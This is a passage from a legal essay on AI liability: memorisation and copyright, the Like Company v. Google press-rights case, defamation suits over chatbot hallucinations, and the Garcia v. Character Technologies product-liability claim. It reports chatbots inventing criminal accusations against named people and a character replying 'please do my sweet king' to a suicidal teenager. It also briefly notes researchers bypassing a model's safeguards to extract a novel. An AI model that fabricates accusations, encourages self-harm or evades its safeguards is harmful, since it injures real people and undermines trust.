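The Munich court did not accept all of this. It took the output from simple prompts as proof that the model had memorised the lyrics, but it did not require that simple prompts be enough to extract them. In its view, weights can contain a copy even if extracting the work takes special knowledge or full access to the model. This makes sense if the question is what the weights contain.

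Safeguards make the American version harder to apply. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. They recovered about 77% of it nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. They recovered about 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards, and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

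Claude yielded more of the novel than Gemini did, but a test based on ease of extraction might suggest that only Gemini contains it. GPT-4.1's low figure may reflect its refusals more than its weights. Long verbatim outputs are strong evidence that a model has memorised a text, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it has not, particularly when a deployer has installed good filters. If the test depends on the product, the same weights can stop counting as a copy when the developer adds a filter and count as one again when the developer releases them.

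A court could avoid some of this by having an expert calculate from the weights how likely the model is to recite a passage, as Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did with Llama. The expert would need access to the model, which a developer with private weights will resist, and the judge would still have to choose a threshold. An even chance of reciting fifty tokens is a convenient measure for researchers, but copyright law does not require it. An author can sensibly begin a case with simple prompts, but they are a poor way for a developer to prove that its model does not contain the author's work.

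### Filtering, retraining or destroying the model

If the weights hold no copy, the developer only has to fix the outputs. Stability did this by blocking Getty's prompts. That gave Getty most of what it could have won on its output claim, so Getty dropped the claim. An output filter is quick to install and doesn't change the rest of the product, but some users get around it, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

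A filter would satisfy only half of the order against OpenAI, because the order also forbids copies of the lyrics in the models. To comply fully, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics of nine songs from the weights, get a licence or withdraw the models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court knew how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model but still put the burden on the provider. The law firm suggests filters, licences and retraining for future versions.

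Retraining a leading model from scratch over nine songs would cost far more than the songs could plausibly earn. It would cost much less to wait for the next model and filter the lyrics out of its training data, or at least remove duplicates. Developers replace their models often anyway. OpenAI, for example, had stopped offering GPT-4 in ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the judgment. A licence may cost even less, and GEMA's purpose is to sell licences. A week before the Suno ruling, it launched a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files for AI developers.

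The most drastic remedy is destruction, which the US Copyright Act allows a judge to order for infringing copies. If a model's weights are a copy of one novel, that power might extend to the whole model, including everything it learned from lawful sources. A judge could decline to use the power and would have good reason to, since destroying the model could harm its users and developer far more than the infringement harmed one author. The threat would still give authors a great deal of leverage in settlement talks. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated files and kept its models.

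American regulators have gone further in privacy cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, settled with the photo app company Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete pictures it had wrongly kept, as well as the models and algorithms. Those models were small and served one purpose, so deleting them was a much smaller loss than deleting a general-purpose chatbot would be.

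### Personal data in a trained model

European data protection law raises the same question about personal data. A developer needs a legal basis to train on such data, and regulators have had to decide whether unlawful training also makes later use of the model unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gave its view in Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. The opinion guides regulators but is not a court ruling.

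The board rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. It regards a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data, whether from the weights or through prompts, is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. This is stricter than Lemley and Cooper's test for copyright, because data that is difficult but still realistic to extract counts against the developer.

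The board says that if the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, although regulators can still punish the developer for the training. If personal data remains in the model and the developer deploys it, regulators have to judge case by case whether the later use is also unlawful. A different company that deploys the model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and how thorough the check must be depends on the risks to the people whose data the model holds. For unlawful training, regulators can fine the developer or order it to delete data and, in some cases, the model.

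## Like Company v. Google: answers built from retrieved articles

A chatbot that uses retrieval can reproduce a text its model never learned, because it fetches the text when the user asks a question. It might closely paraphrase a news article hours after a news site publishes it, even if the developer finished training the model months earlier. Filtering the training data cannot prevent this, and a law that covers only training data would not apply to it.

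*Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25) concerns answers built from retrieved articles. It is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. On 3 November, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the court), proposed how to decide it in his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). The judges have not yet ruled.

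### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals. One publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising. On 21 July 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which he had dreamed of doing for more than 20 years.

As Rijo recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the site's article about the plan. Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. The article contained none of this. Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875.

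Like Company sued Google's Irish subsidiary in the Budapest Regional Court. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and had also reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argued that the answers replaced visits to its website and so undermined its advertising income.

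Like Company relies on a right related to copyright, which a 2019 EU directive gives to press publishers. The right lets a publisher control whether online services copy its articles or make them available to the public. Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles themselves.

A national court that is unsure what EU law means can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice. The Hungarian court did this in spring 2025 and sent four questions. Two were about whether training counts as copying under the publishers' right and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining allows it. The other two were about whether Gemini's answers copied the articles or made them available to the public.

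Gemini almost certainly got the dolphin story from the live website. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* points out that the article appeared during the period of the alleged infringement, so Google is very unlikely to have already trained the model on it. The user had also named the website and the subject. The pool Gemini invented leaves some doubt, but a model can add false details even to a document it has just retrieved. Szpunar found only that Gemini had "presumably" used Like Company's articles.

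In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the court to be cautious, partly because the facts were so unclear. They also noted that a model does not generally learn from the documents it retrieves.

### Are training and answering one act?

At the hearing on 10 March 2026, Szpunar suggested that the court might analyse the whole chain, from training to answer, as a single act. He compared it to a book that somebody copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google replied that each step involves a different right and that the court should not consider them together.

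Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar at the University of Sussex, described the exchange between Google and Szpunar in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (2026). Google cited an earlier judgment of the court, *Austro-Mechana*, and Szpunar objected that the comparison did not hold because that case concerned private copying. Google also invoked international principles of tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

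Whether training and answering count as one act matters because copyright law generally applies only within a country's borders, which is why Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI. If they were one act, and a user in Budapest saw the answer, a European court might be able to judge copying that took place on an American server. Developers would then gain much less by training in a country with permissive law.

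Guadamuz wanted the court to treat training a model and producing an answer separately because they are very different processes. Guadamuz was worried that the comparisons at the hearing mostly involved physical copies of the same work. A pirated book is the same book on both sides of a border, whereas most of a model's answers reproduce nothing from the training data. Bonadio and Guadamuz's *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), which Google funded, argues that short paraphrased summaries fall outside the publishers' right.

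The facts of this case favour Guadamuz's position. The dolphin article seems to have entered the process only after a user asked for it, so treating training and answer as one act would link Gemini's use of that article to the copying of different texts during training. The single-act view fits better when a model has memorised a work, as with the song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, because the developer's copying leads directly to the copy the user receives.

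Even when a model has memorised works, a court may be able to rule on training done abroad without treating all the steps as one act. In the Suno case, as Conventus Law explains, the Munich court prohibited the American training, the memorisation, the offering of the model and the outputs as four separate acts. But the German rule that let it judge the American training applies only to collecting societies, so it would not help a publisher like Like Company.

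### Why Szpunar set the training questions aside

In his opinion, Szpunar dealt with training and answers separately. He advised the judges not to answer the training questions because he considered them hypothetical, as nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In his view, training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right would not cover it even if Google had used the articles.

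He discussed training anyway, in case the judges disagreed, and warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works without permission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026).

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Szpunar read the exception's two limits, lawful access and the opt-out. On his reading, a developer may not collect texts from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical locks. Software must be able to read the opt-out, which can be placed, for example, in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may collect. Szpunar thought that even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current collection software could reliably interpret it.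 He pointed publishers who want to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out to the summary of training data that EU law requires from providers of large models.

The condition of lawful access would expose developers to more liability for using pirated files than Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* did, since he approved the training without excluding such files. On Szpunar's reading, training on books from an obvious pirate site would fall outside the exception.

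Szpunar accepted that training involves acts of reproduction. In discussing those acts, his opinion treats "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying before and during training. If the judges follow his advice and leave training aside, their decision will not settle whether a model's weights can be a copy, and OpenAI's appeal in Munich will proceed without a binding answer from them.

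### When an answer infringes

Szpunar considered retrieval an online use of an article, so the publishers' right applies to it. But the right protects only how an article is written, and anyone may repeat the facts. It is meant to protect a publisher's investment in producing the article without giving the publisher a monopoly on the news.

He said a chatbot's use of an article can infringe in two situations. In the first, the chatbot gets the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall or a technical block on automated collection. In the second, the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

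Either is enough, so a chatbot that bypassed a paywall could create liability even if its answer gave only facts. If the article is free, liability depends on the answer. Gemini could tell a user in a sentence that Kozsó wants to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Liability would be more likely if it retold the whole article in the same order and phrasing. Changing some of the words would not necessarily help, because Szpunar, as Rijo reports, did not regard paraphrase as automatically safe.

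Those tests apply to copying. For making an article available to the public, Szpunar generally requires the article's expression to be systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it. A single answer in which it is recognisable would probably not be enough.

Like Company's example does not appear to meet the test for infringement. The website had no paywall, and much of what Gemini wrote was not in the article. The invented details might mislead readers about Kozsó, but false statements raise different legal questions from copying. On the evidence so far, Google would probably win this dispute if the judges agreed with Szpunar, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as a defeat for Google.

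A deployer can reduce invented details by keeping answers close to the retrieved text, but under this test an answer that stays too close may infringe. The safe course is to report the facts accurately in new words, though a paraphrase is harder to check automatically than a long verbatim quotation.

### Whether Google or the user is responsible

Gemini summarised the article because a user asked it to. Szpunar would still hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. He thought Google seemed to have suitable measures in place.

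Cornelißen notes that Szpunar did not specify those measures, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages and automatic comparison with the original. All of these operate after training. The part of the test about precautions resembles negligence, since a provider may escape liability for an occasional infringing answer if it acts as a careful operator would. How the judges interpret "inherent in its business model" could matter more. Fetching web pages to answer questions is central to Gemini, but reproducing the expression of articles may not be.

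Szpunar's test, unlike the Munich court's reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, does not depend on what the model learned. A company that adds web retrieval to someone else's model could be liable as a deployer without having trained anything. A developer that had licensed all its training data would get no protection from those licences if its chatbot retold a retrieved article too closely.

The remedy would be simpler too, because a deployer can stop retrieving from a website without retraining anything.

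### Can a publisher afford to refuse?

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open on the web implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar disagreed. The software that collects web pages for chatbots is not fundamentally different from the software used for search engines, and Google uses the same programs for both. A publisher that blocked them might therefore become harder to find in Google's search results and lose readers, so leaving its articles open is poor evidence that it consents to chatbots using them.

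Yet Szpunar also wrote that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds these two passages hard to reconcile. Each side's bargaining power depends on what happens to it without a deal. A publisher that blocks Google's software risks losing much of its audience, whereas Google can build its answers from another publisher's articles.

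Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. None cited a competition authority, although five authorities had examined dealings between publishers and AI companies since 2020. The European Commission had opened an investigation into the same conduct eleven months before the opinion. Schrepel accepts that a statement is not wrong merely because it lacks a source.

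Schrepel's criticism is persuasive for a small site that depends on search traffic and whose stories other sites can easily repeat. It is weaker for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, which has more to withhold from Google. The criticism also undermines Szpunar's claim that the outcome is fair more than it undermines his test for infringement, which a judge can apply without deciding who bargains well. But under that test, a short factual summary can keep readers from visiting a publisher's site without infringing the publisher's rights. Bargaining was supposed to correct this problem, but a publisher that cannot afford to block Google has little it can charge Google for.

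Opting out of training would not necessarily stop a model from summarising a publisher's articles. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, but the signal does not cover retrieval.

National governments might strengthen the publishers' position. On 19 November 2026 Szpunar gave another opinion, on a Belgian law about payments from online platforms. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) explains that he would allow a public authority to supervise negotiations and require platforms to disclose the information publishers need to calculate a fee, as long as both sides remained free not to sign a contract. Such rules could help a publisher learn what its articles are worth to Google, but they would not protect its place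 in the search results if the talks failed.

### No judgment yet

Neither of Szpunar's opinions binds the court, although it often follows its Advocates General. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists *Like Company* as under deliberation, and the court had given no judgment by early December 2026. When it does, its reading of EU law will bind the Hungarian court and other national courts facing the same question. The Hungarian court must then decide whether Google infringed Like Company's rights.

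## Walters, Starbuck and the Munich ruling: defamation by AI output

The pool that Gemini invented for Kozsó's dolphins probably harmed nobody, but other invented answers have included false accusations of theft, rape and fraud against named people. People and companies can sue over such answers under defamation law, which protects reputations against false statements.

A defamation claim usually has four elements. The first is a false statement of fact that would damage the claimant's reputation. "The baker went to prison for poisoning a customer" is a statement of fact, whereas "the bread is awful" is an opinion. The statement must reach someone other than the claimant, which lawyers call publication. The speaker must be at fault, and the claimant must suffer damage, although some American states presume damage when the accusation is serious enough.

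In the United States, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove what the Supreme Court in 1964 called "actual malice". This means that the speaker, with or without spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

A training choice cannot defame anyone by itself, because defamation requires a statement that reaches a reader. If a developer carelessly trains a model that would call a certain dentist a convicted fraudster whenever anyone asked about her, she has no claim until somebody asks. In defamation, training matters mainly as evidence of fault. Copyright can work differently, since the Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* held that lyrics stored in the weights infringed even apart from the outputs.

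### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe it

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, an error developers call a hallucination. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within 90 minutes that it was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

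The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, a Georgia state trial court, granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of the ruling. The judge found three separate reasons why Walters had to lose.

One was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the summary as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it could be wrong. He also knew that the version he was using had a knowledge cutoff before the lawsuit.

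The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because even the most careful developer would have to pay for every mistake its language model made. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he had none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination" in ChatGPT and its underlying models, and Walters did not challenge this. The judge relied on the same testimony in finding that Walters had not shown actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure.

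Finally, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

The ruling on fault makes training relevant to the case, because much of what a developer can do about invented answers happens during training. For instance, the developer decides whether to reward a model for admitting that it does not know something. A court that asks whether the developer took reasonable care has to examine such decisions. In *Walters* they helped the developer, partly because only the developer had brought an expert. Another claimant might find an engineer to testify that the developer knew of a better method and rejected it because users liked confident answers.

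Goldman, a law professor, thinks little can be learned from such a weak lawsuit, but he sees a problem with judging developers by the industry's standards, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them and will probably always meet them. He also points out that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail.

A general warning would be a weak basis for that much protection, because it applies equally to every answer and so does not help a reader tell an invented crime from a real one. Inforrm, a media law blog, calls it an open question whether courts will keep giving such warnings the same weight as people come to trust AI more. The Georgia judge did not say that a warning always protects a developer. She relied on what Riehl, an unusually well-informed reader, knew as well as on what OpenAI had told him. The ruling ended the case in the trial court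 but does not bind judges elsewhere.

### Starbuck v. Google: 22 accusations and a chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in the Superior Court of Delaware, a state trial court, in October 2025. Claims Journal reports that he had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but dropped that case.

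Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025. According to Starbuck, Google's AI products showed users claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had joined the Capitol riot, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Some answers mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. He says the products also generated fake sources. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

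On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true and decides only whether the claimant could possibly win. Starbuck may now demand documents and testimony from Google, but he has not yet proved anything. Adams did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

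Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. He described two people who had asked him about them in 2025, one of whom seemed to believe that he had been at the riot. He also relied on text allegedly generated by Google's own AI, which stated that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

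Google replied that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual liar and then believe its confession. It added that manipulative prompts might have produced the confession, but did not argue this about the 22 accusations. Adams held that accepting this argument would mean drawing a conclusion in Google's favour before anyone had seen the evidence. She would not yet disregard Starbuck's theory, "[s]ensational as that theory may be."

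The confession is poor evidence. A language model produces statements about its own design in the same way as statements about Starbuck's supposed crimes, and a chatbot ordinarily has no access to its developer's decisions or to other people's conversations. The exact number of users makes the answer sound well informed, but a model can easily invent a number. Google's internal records will be much more useful. If they showed that someone had trained the model to smear Starbuck, that would be strong evidence of actual malice.

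Google relied on *Walters* for its argument about warnings. Adams distinguished it because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she did not know which users had seen which warnings. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, so scepticism like Riehl's would not necessarily defeat a claim there.

Google also argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of damage. Adams found that Starbuck's stated fear of an attack on him or his family was sufficient for now under either state's law.

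### What a complaint changes

An editor has usually read an accusation before a newspaper prints it, but a chatbot composes one for a single user, and perhaps nobody at the company ever sees it. A public figure will therefore find it very hard to show that anyone there knew the accusation was false. A letter of complaint can change that, because someone at the company then learns which statement is false and why.

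The letter still has to reach someone responsible for the publication, because American law requires a claimant to show actual malice in those individuals. General knowledge somewhere in the company is not enough. The people responsible are hard to identify when hundreds build and run a model. Google said that Starbuck's letters had gone only to its legal department, but Adams would not assume that the department had no responsibility for what the AI produced.

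In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X about false statements by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day. After he posted again in February 2024, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In July and August 2025 Starbuck sent two written notices, which reached Google's legal department. All 22 outputs in the lawsuit came after those notices.

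Adams had not seen the notices, but she held that they could have listed the same false statements and reached people who could have stopped those statements, which would support a finding of actual malice. If the notices mentioned only the Capitol riot, they will be much weaker evidence of actual malice for the shooting story, which appeared in October.

Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024 and argued that the posts complaining about Bard had little relevance to Gemini. Adams thought the two products might share a "defamatory design" and declined to ignore the posts. If other courts agree, a developer that replaces a model may have to check whether the new model repeats the errors people complained about.

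Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring this. An output filter that blocks answers about Starbuck would work quickly but would also block accurate information about him. Retraining might preserve the accurate answers, but it takes longer and could leave some false ones. A court deciding whether Google acted recklessly will need to know which of these fixes Google could realistically have made, and how soon.

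A federal trial court in Illinois may face the same issue. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin let part of a lawsuit by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, kept publishing false claims about him until at least late September, long after he had complained. In one example, an overview described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, which allegedly contained no such claim. These allegations are still unproven.

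### Wolf River's cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a stronger case than Walters because it says its customers believed what they read. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's salespeople noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, but the state had never sued it.

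Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, it will have to prove only negligence. Google's decisions about training and testing would then matter even if nobody at the company had known of the false statement.

Google moved the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to state court. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Google had acted too late, because a letter served with the complaint had already stated how much money was at stake. Bryan did not rule on whether Google had defamed Wolf River.

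### Munich: an AI Overview as Google's own statement

On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I, the trial court that had ruled on the song lyrics, held Google directly liable for false claims in two AI Overviews. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January someone had searched for their online shop, Verlagshaus24, along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). It described subscription traps, linked the publishers to other companies and gave advice on how customers could protect themselves.

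AI Overviews use retrieval, and this one cited a law firm's article as its first source. The article was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

German courts require ordinary search engines to act only when someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody could use the web without them and a search company cannot check every page it lists. Google asked for the same treatment for its AI Overview, but the judges refused because the overview presented its findings in its own words and order, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, that only Google could influence its algorithms, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors. They added that people can search the web without AI Overviews.

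The judges also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The people who wrote the linked pages had not made the accusations, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some effort to check could stay online.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be wrong. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This is a good response to companies that advertise quick answers and then rely on a warning to check them.

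The publishers did not have to prove fault, because the official German text, LG München I (2026), states that fault is irrelevant to an order to stop a violation of this kind. Evidence of how hard the developer had tried to avoid errors, like that given by OpenAI's expert in Georgia, would therefore not have protected Google from the order. The publishers got no compensation, but the order forbids Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

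Notice mattered less than in Delaware. The judges thought Google might reasonably be required to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained on 2 February. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. Google said a machine learning update had since removed it, and newer overviews warned users not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court still issued the order because Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent the claims from returning.

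The judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions. (The American dispute over whether chatbot output is protected speech arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.)

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, a fast, provisional order, and it is not final. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and that the company saw the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because the overview was not false when read in full, but according to PPC Land that court too accepted that Google could be liable in principle.

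### Section 230 and words learned from others

American websites have a protection that is in some ways broader than the one Google sought in Munich. Under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a man writes on Facebook that a dentist is a fraudster, she can sue him but not Facebook, even if Facebook left the post online after she complained.

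The immunity does not cover content that the service itself helps to create, because the statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information as one of its providers. Journalists are responsible for the sentences they write, even though they learn their words and most of their facts from others. This comparison counts against a developer who might argue that other people provided the information because its model learned everything from their texts.

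The argument is especially weak for invented claims. If nobody wrote that Starbuck shot a man in the leg, no other provider supplied the claim. The developer has a better case if its chatbot retrieves a blog post, quotes it accurately and names the blogger. The developer would probably lose the immunity if the chatbot's summary turned "accused of fraud" into "convicted of fraud", because the system added the false part.

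It is harder to say whether Section 230 covers text that a model has memorised. Suppose a model repeats, word for word, a lie about a dentist from a blog in its training data. The blogger wrote the lie, but the developer chose the data, and the chatbot may give the lie as its answer without naming a source. If Section 230 applied, the developer would be immune when its model repeated a memorised lie but liable when the model invented one. The developer would then have little reason to keep defamatory websites out of the training data.

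Neither *Walters* nor the *Starbuck* ruling settles the immunity question. The Georgia judge decided *Walters* on other grounds, and Google did not raise immunity among its three arguments to Adams in *Starbuck*.

### Are invented statements unavoidable?

The Georgia judge feared that Walters's theory would make it impossible to offer a language model. This fear assumes that even a careful developer cannot prevent every invented answer. That is true of today's models, though they differ greatly in how often they guess.

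Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often, when they fail to answer correctly, they give a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

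These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly. At 4%, the second would answer one or two wrongly and decline the rest.

Some made-up answers may be unavoidable, but a rate of 59% evidently is not. Walters lost on negligence partly because he could not say what a reasonable company would have done differently. A claimant today could ask why a developer released a model that guesses in more than half of these cases when a competitor's model hardly ever does. The developer might answer that a model that guesses less also withholds some correct answers, or that its own model can answer more questions correctly to begin with. A court could weigh those reasons without holding the developer liable for every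 mistake.

The test is limited evidence because it measures how models handle facts they do not know, whereas the Munich overview wrongly attributed one company's reputation to another, even though the source was one click away. Google's low figures for Gemini 4 would not help it much against Starbuck either, because his case concerns output its systems gave people in 2025.

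## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the chatbot as a defective product

Defamation law protects people from false statements about themselves, so it doesn't cover much of the harm a chatbot can do to its own user. A message can push a lonely teenager towards suicide without containing a false statement about anyone. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have therefore turned to product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay when a defective product hurts someone.

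### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in making a product whose design is sound, such as a loose wire in one kettle. A design defect is present in every unit, such as a metal kettle handle that gets too hot to hold. A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger they would not notice for themselves, such as steam that bursts out when the lid opens.

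A harmful answer from a chatbot rarely fits the definition of a manufacturing defect. All users of the same version of a model share the same weights, and the randomness in its answers is deliberate, so there is no faulty copy to compare with the good ones. Claimants mostly rely on defects in design and warnings instead.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, like a kettle with a handle that burns the user. Under the other test, the claimant has to show that the manufacturer could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design, such as a plastic handle that costs a few cents more.

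States differ on which test applies to design defects. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make claimants prove an alternative design. California allows a claimant to rely on consumer expectations or on a weighing of risks and benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, the manufacturer has to justify its design once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. California courts allow the consumer expectations test only for products that ordinary people understand well enough to judge.

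The choice of design-defect test determines how far into a chatbot's development a court has to look. Under a consumer-expectations test, a claimant can rely largely on the chatbot's outputs, because consumers' expectations concern what it does in use. If the test requires proof of an alternative design, the claimant has to examine how the company built the chatbot and show what it could have done differently at that stage.

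### The death of Sewell Setzer

Character.AI is an app in which users chat with artificial characters, including celebrities, fictional people and supposed therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies. Until the summer of 2024, app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children as young as 12.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and came to feel he was in love with one. Some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew to his bedroom and gave up basketball. A therapist, who did not know about the app, thought social media was to blame. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told the character he could "come home" right now. The character replied,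 "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that hers was the first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death by suicide.

### Training data in the complaint, features in the remedy

Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, blamed both what the model had learned and how the company had built the app around it. She alleged that the company had trained the model on datasets widely known for toxic conversations and sexually explicit material, including images of child abuse. She called this "garbage in, garbage out", a programmers' phrase meaning that bad data produces bad results. She also alleged that the company fed users' conversations back into training, making her son's exploitation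 part of the product.

Garcia also objected to the app's features, complaining that characters stammered, appeared to type and insisted that they were real people, and that the app did not properly check users' ages or let them exclude sexual content. Her lawyers tested it with an account that gave the user's age as 13. Eight times, a message appeared saying that a character's text broke the company's guidelines, but other explicit text got through. The company evidently had an output filter that could recognise some of the material.

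Garcia listed seven reasonable alternative designs: restricting the app to adults, charging a compulsory fee to keep children out, displaying clear warnings, making it easy to report problems, offering parental controls, setting protective defaults for young users, and removing the features that made characters seem human. None of these changes the training data. Data appears again only in the remedies she sought, which included tracing how the company had used children's conversations, retraining models that kept producing self-harm content, and deleting models built on improperly obtained data.

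### A product, except for its ideas

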